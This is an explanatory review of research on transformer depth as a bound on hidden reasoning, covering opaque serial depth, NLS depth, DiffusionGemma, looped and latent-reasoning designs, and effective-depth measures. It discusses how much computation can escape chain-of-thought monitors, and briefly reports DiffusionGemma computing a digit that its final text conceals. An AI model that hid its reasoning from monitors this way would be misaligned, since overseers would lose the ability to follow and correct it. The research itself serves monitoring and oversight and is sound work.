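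The comparison is uneven, because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and a context of 128,000. Later results from the same calculator reverse the order. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, report 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for a dense version with 31 billion. They found that the calculator counts a step that sorts tokens by expert. The model sorts them only for efficiency and later undoes the sort, so a minimal circuit could leave it out. Until someone corrects for this and matches the number of layers, the calculator's results can't show which design is shallower.

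### Redwood's version

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific definition, NLS depth, developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A system has NLS depth at most D if some permitted circuit computes the same function and has no opaque path longer than D.

In this version, a gate can be any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one, and the circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. Sheffield and colleagues chose a fixed limit because "polynomial size" is defined only for a family of growing networks, and a developer usually wants the depth of a single network. They estimate that the limit is about a million times what current frontier models need. It is still far too small for a lookup table, since a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens allows about 10²⁷ different five-token prompts. The circuit may round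 numbers differently from the original network, but a shallower model that only matches its benchmark scores doesn't count as the same function.

Their main contribution is a rule for which nodes count as interpretable. It has three conditions:

- The model's initial training must have taught it to produce something people can understand at these nodes. Code, images and audio qualify as well as text.
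- The nodes may output only tokens that got their meaning from that training (or special markers with a meaning of their own, such as one for the end of a text).
- Nobody may have modified the model to use the tokens as a different type of data. A developer could otherwise train a network to encode its internal vectors as long passages of text, decode them again at the next step, and claim that the model reasons in English.

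Sheffield and colleagues also rule out backpropagation through these nodes. Backpropagation traces errors backwards through a network to adjust its weights. Backpropagating through a token would shape it to help the later layers, whether or not it kept its human meaning.

The rule is lenient about ordinary training. It counts chain-of-thought tokens as interpretable even if reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, turns them into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this leniency because they want a number that a developer can calculate before training starts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are less definite about such tokens and say that enough reinforcement learning could make a chain of thought uninterpretable.

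For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vectors and S is the number of tokens in the context. Most of the depth comes from sums over the vectors, so doubling d adds only 4 steps per layer, while doubling L doubles the whole figure.

### Why 4,490 becomes 1,954

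For Gemma 3 1B, the approximation gives 4 × 11 + 15 + 17 = 76 steps per layer, or 1,976 for all 26 layers. Sheffield and colleagues also counted the model in detail and got 1,954. They found 73 steps for each of the 22 layers with short-range attention, 79 for each of the other four, and 32 for choosing the next token. The approximation therefore overcounts most layers by 3 steps, undercounts the other four by 3, and omits the last 32 steps. These errors mostly cancel, leaving the total 22 steps too high.

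The difference from 4,490 is much larger. The table compares the two counts for one layer with short-range attention. A zero means the stage runs in parallel with others and doesn't lengthen the longest path.

| Stage | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise the input to attention | 17 | 0 |
| Compute queries, keys and values | 12 | 10 |
| Normalise, rotate and scale queries and keys | 17 | 0 |
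| Compare queries with keys | 9 | 9 |
| Turn the scores into weights | 11 | 3 |
| Add up the weighted values | 10 | 10 |
| Combine the heads | 12 | 10 |
| Normalise the result, add it to the residual stream | 18 | 3 |
| Normalise the input to the MLP | 17 | 0 |
| Apply the MLP | 28 | 25 |
| Normalise the result, add it to the residual stream | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 169 | 73 |

Normalisation explains most of the gap. To normalise a vector, the network works out the vector's overall size and divides by it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this before the next matrix multiplication. But dividing after the multiplication gives the same result, so a circuit can work out the size and do the multiplication at the same time. In the five rows that involve normalisation, the total falls from 87 steps to 6, which is 81 of the 96 steps saved.

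The different gates matter less. Gemma's internal values have 16 bits, so two of them fit into one 32-bit value, and the first gate in a sum can take four numbers instead of two. A gate can also multiply its inputs by fixed weights and add the results in a single step. Together, these reduce a weighted sum of 1,152 numbers from 12 steps to 10.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition would also allow most of the reordering, since it too takes the minimum over circuits. The two figures differ by a factor of 2.3 mainly because one team looked harder for a shallow circuit. A comparison of two models' depths should therefore use the same optimisations in both counts.

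### DiffusionGemma

The choice of interpretable nodes can affect opaque serial depth much more than the choice of gates. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current draft and, for each position, an average of the possible tokens' vectors, weighted by each token's probability. If "8" and "9" are about equally probable at some position, the draft can show only one of them, but the averaged vector contains a mixture of both.

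Engels and colleagues calculated the depth both ways:

- If these vectors are not interpretable, an opaque path can run through all 48 steps. The bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the 21,235 for the Gemma 4 model that DiffusionGemma is based on.
- If they are, every opaque path ends after one step. The bound is then 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure.

The higher figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would cut the depth to about a third. But the redundant sorting step inflates the Gemma 4 figure. Engels and colleagues say the ratio should in theory be roughly the number of steps.

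To test whether the vectors are interpretable, Engels and colleagues restricted what each one could carry. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the others. The model still did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. On 800 user prompts, more than 85% of the tokens kept, even at the first step, matched or resembled a token that ended up at or near the same position. The vectors thus seem to contain mostly guesses about the final text. Engels and colleagues admit that the argument isn't conclusive, and the unexplained tokens could still matter.

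Sheffield and colleagues count DiffusionGemma's vectors as opaque anyway, because the model could not output a weighted average of tokens as text. Their rule can be applied before training. Engels and colleagues needed a trained model, and their finding may not hold for a successor with a different design or far more reinforcement learning.

Reasoning can be hard to follow even when the intermediate states are interpretable. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". A person who saw only the finished text would miss this step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly note that a reader who sees a draft change from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7" learns that the model changed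 its guess, but not why.

Engels and colleagues also tested how well a monitor could infer from a model's output what had influenced its answer. The monitor did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. But DiffusionGemma's answers in these tests spanned many blocks, and it passes only text from one block to the next, so the result is weaker evidence about reasoning within a single block.

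### Loops, recurrence and latent reasoning

A looped transformer gains depth by running some or all of its layers several times before it outputs a token. If it runs all of them k times, its opaque serial depth is k times that of a single run. Raschka argues in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that looping only adds hidden computation in the way that extra layers do, and that a larger model would have the same effect. The depth measure is consistent with this, since 60 layers run twice have about the same depth as 120 layers run once. But a developer can raise the number of loops much more easily than the number of layers.

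One variant is far deeper than its number of loops suggests. In an ordinary transformer, a layer reads the keys and values that the same layer produced at earlier positions, so information can move to later tokens or higher layers but never to lower layers. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes a looped model that saves memory by storing the keys and values of only the last five of its ten loops. The sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored, so the next token's first loop can read a result from the previous token's sixth. This can happen again at every later token, with each one adding about five loops to an opaque path, so the depth grows with the length of the text.

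Recurrent networks pass a hidden state from each token to the next. Writing T for the number of tokens, L for the number of layers and D for the length of the vectors, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give these rates of growth:

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows like |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) |
| General recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Latent chain of thought with n steps | nL(log T + log D) |
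| Memory that stores uninterpretable vectors | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

Some recurrent designs are shallower than the second row implies. Mamba updates a hidden state token by token, but a mathematically equivalent computation combines the updates in a tree, much like the 1,024 permutations. Sheffield and colleagues therefore find only a moderate increase in depth over a transformer. DeltaNets, a related design that the recent model Kimi-K3 uses, also have a moderate increase, though a somewhat larger one. Circuit depth depends on the function rather than on how a program runs it, so it distinguishes these designs from networks whose updates must be computed one after another.

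Latent reasoning has a much stronger effect on opaque serial depth. Meta's COCONUT feeds the network's final vector, rather than a token, back into the first layer. A thousand such steps make the system a thousand times as deep as one pass. For a network like Gemma 3 1B, the bound would be nearly 2 million.

The two groups disagree about models that feed back a weighted mixture of tokens, a design between feeding back text and feeding back vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the mixtures interpretable, since they consist of familiar tokens and the training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never received such mixtures in its initial training. For a chain of 1,000 mixtures, their values for opaque serial depth differ by a factor of 1,000.

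Architectures that keep passing tokens have depths far below these figures. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model with an ordinary chain of thought exceeds an NLS depth of 17,000. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, which is optimal under a well-known scaling law, and compute keeps growing fivefold each year, then depth will grow by a factor of about 5^(1/8), or 1.22, per year, doubling every three to four years.

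### OpenAI's statement about Astra

The question became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, which would mean it runs some of its layers repeatedly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, criticised the reporting. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that the computation graph depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

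If Pachocki's "depth" means roughly what Sheffield and colleagues mean, his statement rules out the most worrying designs, because a model that reasoned in vectors over thousands of tokens would be thousands of times as deep as GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's models before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and still be consistent with the statement. At the rate of growth above, ordinary scaling would take more than three years to double depth.

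Nobody outside OpenAI can check the figure. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose architecture is public, calculating both the same way. OpenAI gave a multiple of GPT-4's depth, but GPT-4's architecture is also secret, and the quoted statement doesn't define a step or specify where a path ends.

### Steps that do very little

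Sheffield and colleagues concede that a flaw in their definition makes the opaque serial depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro misleadingly high. Each layer runs the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm twice. The algorithm repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a table of 16 numbers until their sums are right. Each run adds 100 steps, so the 61 layers together add 12,200. But with so few numbers and no learned weights, the algorithm can't do any reasoning worth worrying about.

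Larger gates would fix this case. The 16 numbers take up 512 bits, so they would fit into a gate with two 256-bit inputs, and a few such gates could replace the whole algorithm. But gates of that size could also absorb small learned parts of the network, unless the definition treated the weights as inputs. A larger table would also need even larger gates. Sheffield and colleagues would rather let developers argue for exceptions, or find a measure that gives less weight to steps that involve little computation. Leaving the algorithm out shortens the model's longest path by only 25%.

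They consider Kimi-K3 a harder case. Its extra depth comes from the DeltaNet layers, which process a lot of information. They think this depth deserves some concern, though less than the same depth from stacked layers would.

### How far to trust the bound

The published figures are upper bounds on capacity, and nobody has proved good lower bounds. A circuit of depth d with two-input gates can read at most 2ᵈ inputs, so an output that depends on 32,768 tokens needs a depth of at least 15. Proving a much stronger bound is very hard, for the same reason that nobody has ruled out that TC0 contains every polynomial-time problem. As far as anyone can prove, the NLS depth of Gemma 3 1B may lie anywhere between 15 and 1,954.

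An upper bound is still useful for reassurance, because a model can't complete a longer chain than its bound allows. But each step the bound counts is tiny compared with a step of reasoning. A permutation of five objects fits into 32 bits, so one of Redwood's gates can compose two of them, and a circuit of depth 10 can compose 1,024. The bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, almost 200 times that depth. Yet for 26 layers, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction guarantees only 32 permutations, and the line they fitted to trained models suggests about 420. A transformer has to spend most of its steps on long sums and can't use them in whatever order suits the problem. Nobody has worked out how many of these steps it takes to plan a deception, for example, so there is no threshold to compare 1,954 with.

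Like the depth from the TC0 proof, the bound is the same for every prompt. Effective depth aims to measure how many layers contribute to a particular answer, which requires the model's activations. Training can also increase how much of its reasoning a model hides without changing the bound. Researchers have trained models to do several steps of a chain of thought inside a single forward pass, and Sheffield and colleagues confirm that this leaves NLS depth unchanged.

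Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum depth over all circuits may not be the right measure in practice, because a cleverly compressed circuit could make a system look shallow even if it reasons at length. For practical decisions, they suggest considering only circuits that experts find natural. That would be sensible, but it would bring back some of the judgement about implementation that circuit depth was meant to avoid.

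Sheffield and colleagues present NLS depth as a proxy, to be used alongside direct tests of whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning and of what the model can do without a chain of thought. They argue that the results of such tests depend on the choice of tasks and on how hard the testers try to get the best out of the model. The tests also require a trained model, and by then the developer has already paid for the architecture. NLS depth can be calculated from just the design, the training recipe and the intended use. Sheffield and colleagues considered also requiring that the chain of thought stay legible, but a developer couldn't know in advance whether it would, and might be tempted to train the text to look clean even if it didn't reflect the model's reasoning.

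They also argue that the errors are small compared with the changes they most want to detect. The optimisations for Gemma 3 1B changed the bound by a factor of 2.3, while a thousand steps of latent reasoning change it by a factor of 1,000. This is a good argument for using the measure to detect a switch to latent reasoning. It doesn't help much with a looped model that is two or three times as deep as its predecessor, because the method's uncertainty is then as large as the difference.

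The measure would miss one dangerous change. If models that are already deeply recurrent switched from exchanging text to exchanging vectors, their NLS depth might stay almost the same. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation in any group of models that exchange information without readable tokens.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks AI companies to publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning, with opaque serial depth as the baseline measure. A company could still pursue a new design that exceeded its limit. The policy would state in advance what stress-test evidence could show that people can still monitor the model, and how the company would weigh monitorability against performance.

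## Measuring how many layers a model uses

Effective depth is an estimate of how many layers contribute new computation rather than refining a prediction the model has already formed. Unlike opaque serial depth, it describes the model's use of its layers. Researchers have several ways to measure it.

### Reading a prediction off each layer

The oldest method is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the vector after layer 10 is as long as the vector after the last layer, and one can apply the model's final step to it early. Writing h_l for the vector after layer l and U for the step that turns the final vector into a score for each possible token:

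$$p_l = \text{softmax}(U\,\text{norm}(h_l))$$

Here norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing.

A middle layer may hold the answer in a form that U can't decode. The tuned lens (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains a small map for each layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's vector. The map compensates for what the later layers would have done, so the tuned lens is less useful for measuring how much those layers do. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens for this reason.

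Researchers gave models from five families, with up to 14 billion parameters, short stories ending with a phrase like "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so that the next token had to name a family relation. In every model, the lens began to show family words with very high probability about two thirds of the way through the layers. The exact point varied between model families with similar architectures, from earliest in Phi-4 to latest in the Qwen2.5 models. A late reading can therefore reflect a difference in how the model encodes its answer rather than a delay in working it out.

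Curth and colleagues connect the two-thirds point to four stages of inference that Lad and colleagues described in 2024:

1. Detokenization: the first layers combine tokens into larger units, such as words.
2. Feature engineering: the next layers build up features of the text.
3. Prediction ensembling: later layers turn those features into candidates for the next token.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers suppress irrelevant features and settle the prediction.

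These four stages describe what layers at different depths do on average, not the steps in solving a particular problem.

### Comparing each layer's update with the residual stream

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) mainly studied Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They ran most of their tests on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and repeated the main tests on other Llama and Qwen models.

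They started with two numbers for each layer. If h is the residual stream that enters the layer and u is what the layer adds to it, these are

$$\text{relative size} = \frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad \text{cosine similarity} = \frac{u\cdot h}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

Suppose h is (10, 0). An update of (0, 2) has a relative size of 0.2 and a cosine similarity of 0, so it adds something new. An update of (−2, 0) has the same relative size but a similarity of −1, so it erases part of what is already there. An update of (2, 0) has a similarity of 1 and strengthens what is there.

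In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The cosine similarity was briefly positive near the start, mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and then turned positive where the relative size dropped. This suggests that the second half mostly strengthens what the first half has written.

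Part of the drop in relative size is expected because the residual stream grows as layers add to it. An update of length 2 is 20% of a stream of length 10 but only 5% of one of length 40. Training could make up for this with larger weights in later layers, but most developers use weight decay, which penalises large weights. The cosine similarity is also limited, because it reflects only the erasure when a layer erases an old feature and writes a new one in the same update. Csordás and colleagues treat both measures as hints of a change in the middle of the network, which they test by intervening.

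### Skipping a layer

Their intervention has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record what every layer adds.
2. Run it again with one layer skipped, so that the next layer receives the residual stream unchanged.
3. For each later layer, divide the change in its update by the size of its original update.

They kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, in case a late layer matters only on rare occasions.

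Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers did, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but hurt the model's prediction about as much. The late layers thus seem to affect the prediction without building on the output of other late layers.

In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for the tokens up to some position and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. If a late layer had computed an intermediate result that the model needed again, skipping it should have changed later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. The architecture explains only part of this. Later tokens can use a layer's output only in the layers above it, and a late layer has few layers above it, but a layer just past the middle has nearly half the network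 above it.

The logit lens showed a change at about the same layer as these tests, after which the intermediate predictions quickly approached the final one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the prediction of the current token.

They then looked for signs that harder problems use more layers. For this they defined a depth score, an average of the layer numbers in which each layer l is weighted by its importance e_l:

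$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

With four layers, importances of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give a score of 1.25, and reversing their order gives 3.75. In the experiments, importance was measured with the test on later tokens, using 20 questions at each level of difficulty. The score stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across questions that chain different numbers of facts.

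Another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, replaced a single token's vector at a single layer with an uninformative average to test how late in the network the model still uses that token. If the model solved an arithmetic problem one operation at a time inside a single pass, it should depend on the numbers for the last operation until a later layer than the other numbers. Instead, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and very little after it.

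Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 open base models, deeper models tend to score higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for other aspects of scale. To see what the extra layers do, they trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a much shallower model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. This is weaker evidence than the skipping tests, because the larger model could also do something new that the best matches don't reveal.

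Transformers don't have to use a fixed depth, though. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, the models used later layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same layers, and when models were trained to predict only the answer rather than both the question and the answer.

### Turning the middle of the network into a number

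Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied these tests to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. To compare models, they needed one number for each, and they proposed three definitions of effective depth:

- the layer where the cosine similarity turns from negative to positive
- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final one (a measure of how different they are) falls below half its maximum
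- the layer where the top five tokens of the two predictions first overlap by more than 0.3

The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, with the share of total depth in brackets. Hu and colleagues count layers from 0, so they add 1 before dividing.

| Model | Layers | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 (75%) | 22 (82%) | 23 (86%) |
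| 7B | 28 | 20 (75%) | 25 (93%) | 26 (96%) |
| 14B | 48 | 32 (69%) | 41 (88%) | 45 (96%) |
| 32B | 64 | 46 (73%) | 58 (92%) | 60 (95%) |

By the cosine criterion, larger models use more layers but about the same share of their total. The share rises slightly with model size by the other two criteria.

Hu and colleagues also tested versions of these models that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought. The results don't suggest that this training taught the models to do more in each forward pass. On AIME 2024, a high-school maths contest, the 14B reasoning model had effective depths of 30, 41 and 44 by the three criteria, and its base model had 30, 42 and 45. They attribute the better reasoning to longer text rather than deeper computation per token.

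The results are less consistent when comparing easy and hard tasks. From HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, to GSM8K, the 32B base model's effective depth rises from 43 to 46 by the cosine criterion but falls from 60 to 57 by KL divergence. Both shifts are small, so Hu and colleagues reasonably conclude that models don't use many more layers on harder problems. But on GSM8K this model's effective depth varies by 13 layers depending on the criterion, so the method could easily miss a real change of two or three. They acknowledge that the logit-lens criteria are somewhat unstable. The KL criterion, for example, gives the 1.5B reasoning model an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K, compared with 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

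Both teams also averaged results over many tokens, which may hide differences between easy and hard problems, because most tokens in the answer to a hard problem are easy to predict. Curth and colleagues looked only at the token that names the family relation, and varied the length of the chain of relations needed to infer it. In several of the larger models, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also bad at the task.

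Curth and colleagues found a clearer effect in small models that they fine-tuned on the stories. When they updated all the weights, the models reached the right answer in later layers for harder stories, but lost their general language ability. Models kept that ability when only their attention weights were updated, in a limited way, but the answer then emerged at about the same depth however long the chain was. The researchers suggest that a general-purpose model has to reserve many of its layers for ordinary language processing, which would leave fewer for hard problems.

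### The deep-thinking ratio

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines a deep-thinking ratio, which is the share of tokens in a response for which the model's prediction comes close to its final form only in the last layers.

For each generated token t and each layer l, they take the logit lens's prediction p_{t,l} and compute its distance from the final prediction p_{t,L}, where L is the number of layers:

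$$D_{t,l} = H\!\left(\tfrac{p_{t,L}+p_{t,l}}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p_{t,L}) - \tfrac12 H(p_{t,l})$$

H is entropy, which is larger when a prediction spreads its probability more evenly. This distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical predictions and 1 bit for predictions that have no possible token in common.

A token settles at the first layer where the distance is at most a threshold g. With c_t for that layer, T for the number of tokens and ρ for a chosen depth fraction, the ratio is

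$$\text{DTR} = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } c_t \ge \lceil \rho L\rceil}{T}$$

Chen and colleagues use g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85.

Suppose a 32-layer model writes "7 + 6 = 13" as five tokens, and that "+" settles at layer 6, "=" at 19, "7" at 26, "6" at 28 and "13" at 30. (These layers are invented, but Chen and colleagues did find that function words often settle early, while answers and whatever follows an operator settle late.)

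| Depth fraction ρ | First layer that counts as late | Late tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 26 | 7, 6, 13 | 0.6 |
| 0.85 | 28 | 6, 13 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 13 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 31 | none | 0 |

A lower depth fraction lets more layers count as late, so the ratio can only rise or stay the same. Chen and colleagues write the opposite when discussing this setting, which contradicts their own formula. A ratio is hard to interpret without the depth fraction used to compute it.

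The settling rule is also looser than Chen and colleagues suggest by calling it strict. They apply the threshold to the smallest distance so far, which first reaches the threshold at the same layer as the distance itself. A prediction that comes within the threshold of the final one at layer 12, drifts away and returns at layer 30 therefore counts as settled at layer 12.

### How the ratio relates to accuracy

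Chen and colleagues tested eight variants of reasoning models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families on three maths contests and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They sampled 25 responses to each question, sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio, and correlated the ratio with each group's accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The average correlation with accuracy was −0.594 for response length, so longer responses were usually less accurate, and 0.605 for the best of four measures of the model's confidence.

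A correlation over five group averages can be high even if the ratio is a poor guide to any single response. The correlation can also vary widely between similar tests. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, it was 0.855 on AIME 2025 and −0.657 on AIME 2024, two editions of the same contest. The correlation also depends on the distance measure. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with KL divergence, the correlation for one GPT-OSS model on AIME 2025 fell from 0.869 to −0.698.

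The ratio seems useful for choosing among responses to the same question. Chen and colleagues generated 48 responses, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. For both models and on all four benchmarks, this matched or beat a vote over all 48, by at most 3.4 percentage points, or about one problem in a 30-problem contest. They computed the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each response and stopped generating the half with the lowest ratios at that point, which cut the computation by about half.

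Surprisingly, 50 tokens are enough. A reasoning model has barely restated the problem by then, so a high ratio can't reflect effort spent on the hard part. It may instead identify responses that start directly.

One of their examples also shows why the share of late-settling tokens doesn't measure the total amount of work. For one geometry question, GPT-OSS-120B gave a correct response of 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0%, and an incorrect one of 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9%. The correct response therefore had about 700 late-settling tokens, and the incorrect one had nearly 3,900.

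GPT-OSS-120B also becomes more accurate and has a lower ratio when users ask it for more reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens and needs less depth for each. They warn against comparing ratios between models or between settings of one model.

### Whether the two measures agree

Hu and colleagues found that depth use barely changes across tasks of different difficulty, while Chen and colleagues found differences between responses within one benchmark that were large enough to predict accuracy. Both results can be true, because the studies used different comparisons and different measures. Effective depth marks a turning point in a curve averaged over many tokens, and that curve may hardly move if the share of late-settling tokens rises from 14% to 19%.

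Effective depth doesn't rise with question difficulty, and the deep-thinking ratio may even fall, although one would expect both to rise if they measured how much work a model does in a forward pass. Some of the correlation between the ratio and accuracy could come from easy questions, which models answer more accurately and which may produce higher ratios. This is possible because the five groups, as Chen and colleagues describe them, mix responses to different questions. The majority-vote experiment avoids this problem, but its gains were small.

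The mix of tokens is another possible explanation. If function words settle early and numbers settle late, a rambling response will have a lower ratio than a terse one, even when the model handles every number the same way. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) documents a similar problem in comparisons of depth effects between bodies of text. In the comparisons most at risk, every positive overall effect reversed when the researchers excluded whitespace tokens. They recommend reporting depth effects separately for each token type. The same check would make Chen and colleagues' correlations more convincing.

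The ratio may also partly measure confidence. Suppose the lens gives "13" a probability of 20% at layer 27, already more than any other token, and the final prediction gives it 100%. The distance between these predictions is 0.61 bits, so the token hasn't settled, although its leading candidate never changes again. If the final probability were only 50%, the distance would be much smaller and the token might have settled earlier. Confident responses would then tend to have higher ratios, and confidence alone predicts accuracy. Chen and colleagues show that the ratio has a higher average correlation with accuracy than confidence does, but they don't show that it helps predict accuracy among equally confident responses.

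### What changes in the last layers

Late changes can also come from calibration, which means adjusting probabilities to match how often the model is right. Curth and colleagues found that in almost all their models, the prediction narrowed to a few family words, then spread out again in the final layers. They suggest that the last layers may be correcting overconfidence. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens gave the right answer at intermediate layers for up to 50% of the longest stories, but the final prediction was right for only 10% and often ranked a blank first. Curth and colleagues think this may be because they didn't use the prompt format intended for the model. Either way, that model's late layers changed the output a great deal without improving the reasoning.

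Calibration affects some measures more than others. If the last layers lower the probability of "13" from 100% to 50%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.31 bits. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the token still counts as settled before the change. The probability would have to fall below about 30% for the divergence to exceed the threshold. Late sharpening, as in the example where the probability rises from 20% to 100%, is therefore more likely to inflate the deep-thinking ratio than late softening is.

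In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) give the late layers a much more important role. They trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of several models and picked out features that were more active when the model wrote a chain of thought than when it answered directly. In the Qwen3 models, these "reasoning features" were most active in the last quarter of the layers, where the overall size of the residual stream also peaked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is concentrated there.

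The rise with depth is weak evidence for this, because the residual stream grows as layers add to it, whatever the model is doing. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the squared size of a residual stream vector is close to the sum of the squared feature activations, so larger vectors should have more active features. Comparing vectors at the same layer gives better evidence, and these were larger during a chain of thought than during a direct answer. But the two kinds of text also contain different tokens. The high-scoring tokens in late layers included words like "if" and "but", so the features may partly track how reasoning is phrased.

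### Why layers used are not serial steps

Even a perfect count of the layers that matter would not give the number of dependent steps. Suppose ten layers each look up one fact directly from the prompt, and an eleventh combines the facts. Removing any of the eleven would spoil the answer, so the model uses all of them, but the longest chain of dependent steps has only two.

Residual connections let a signal pass through each layer of a transformer or go around it. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) studies the same kind of connection in image classifiers, which have blocks instead of transformer layers. With three blocks, a signal can take 2³ = 8 paths. One avoids all three blocks, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. A network with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ paths, and more than 95%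 of them go through between 19 and 35 blocks.

Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a trained residual network with 54 blocks (110 layers), and for most blocks the accuracy barely changed. In a 15-layer network without residual connections, deleting any one layer reduced performance to chance. Removing ten of the 54 blocks leaves only about a thousandth of the paths through the network, yet the error rate rose only to around 20% on a task with ten classes. The error rate also rose gradually as they swapped more blocks around. They compare the network to an ensemble, a group of smaller networks that vote on the answer.

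They also measured how much of the gradient travels along paths of each length. Most of it came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep, because the gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through. This shows that training relied on short paths, but it doesn't prove that the trained network ignores long ones. Since each block is nonlinear, the output doesn't split exactly into a contribution from each path.

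*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) gives further evidence from the same image task. A network with a depth of 14 and ten parallel functions in each block had an error rate of 6.42%, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters. Since the shallow network was about as accurate as the deep ones, the task can't have needed 110 steps in a row.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle by which each layer of a language model turns the residual stream. In Pythia-410m, the middle layers turned it by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens, and the exceptions were mostly the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, the angle per layer shrank roughly in proportion to 1/depth. This suggests that the extra layers don't simply add further stages of abstraction, since one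 would then expect the early layers of deep and shallow models to look alike and the deep models to continue from there.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained at many sizes, and separated the part of the prediction error that depends on depth. This part of the error fell as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves it. The average of many noisy estimates improves at a similar rate. Neighbouring layers' updates also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which fits independent corrections better than gradual movement along a smooth path. After comparing the models with small networks trained under controlled conditions, they concluded that most layers work like an ensemble.

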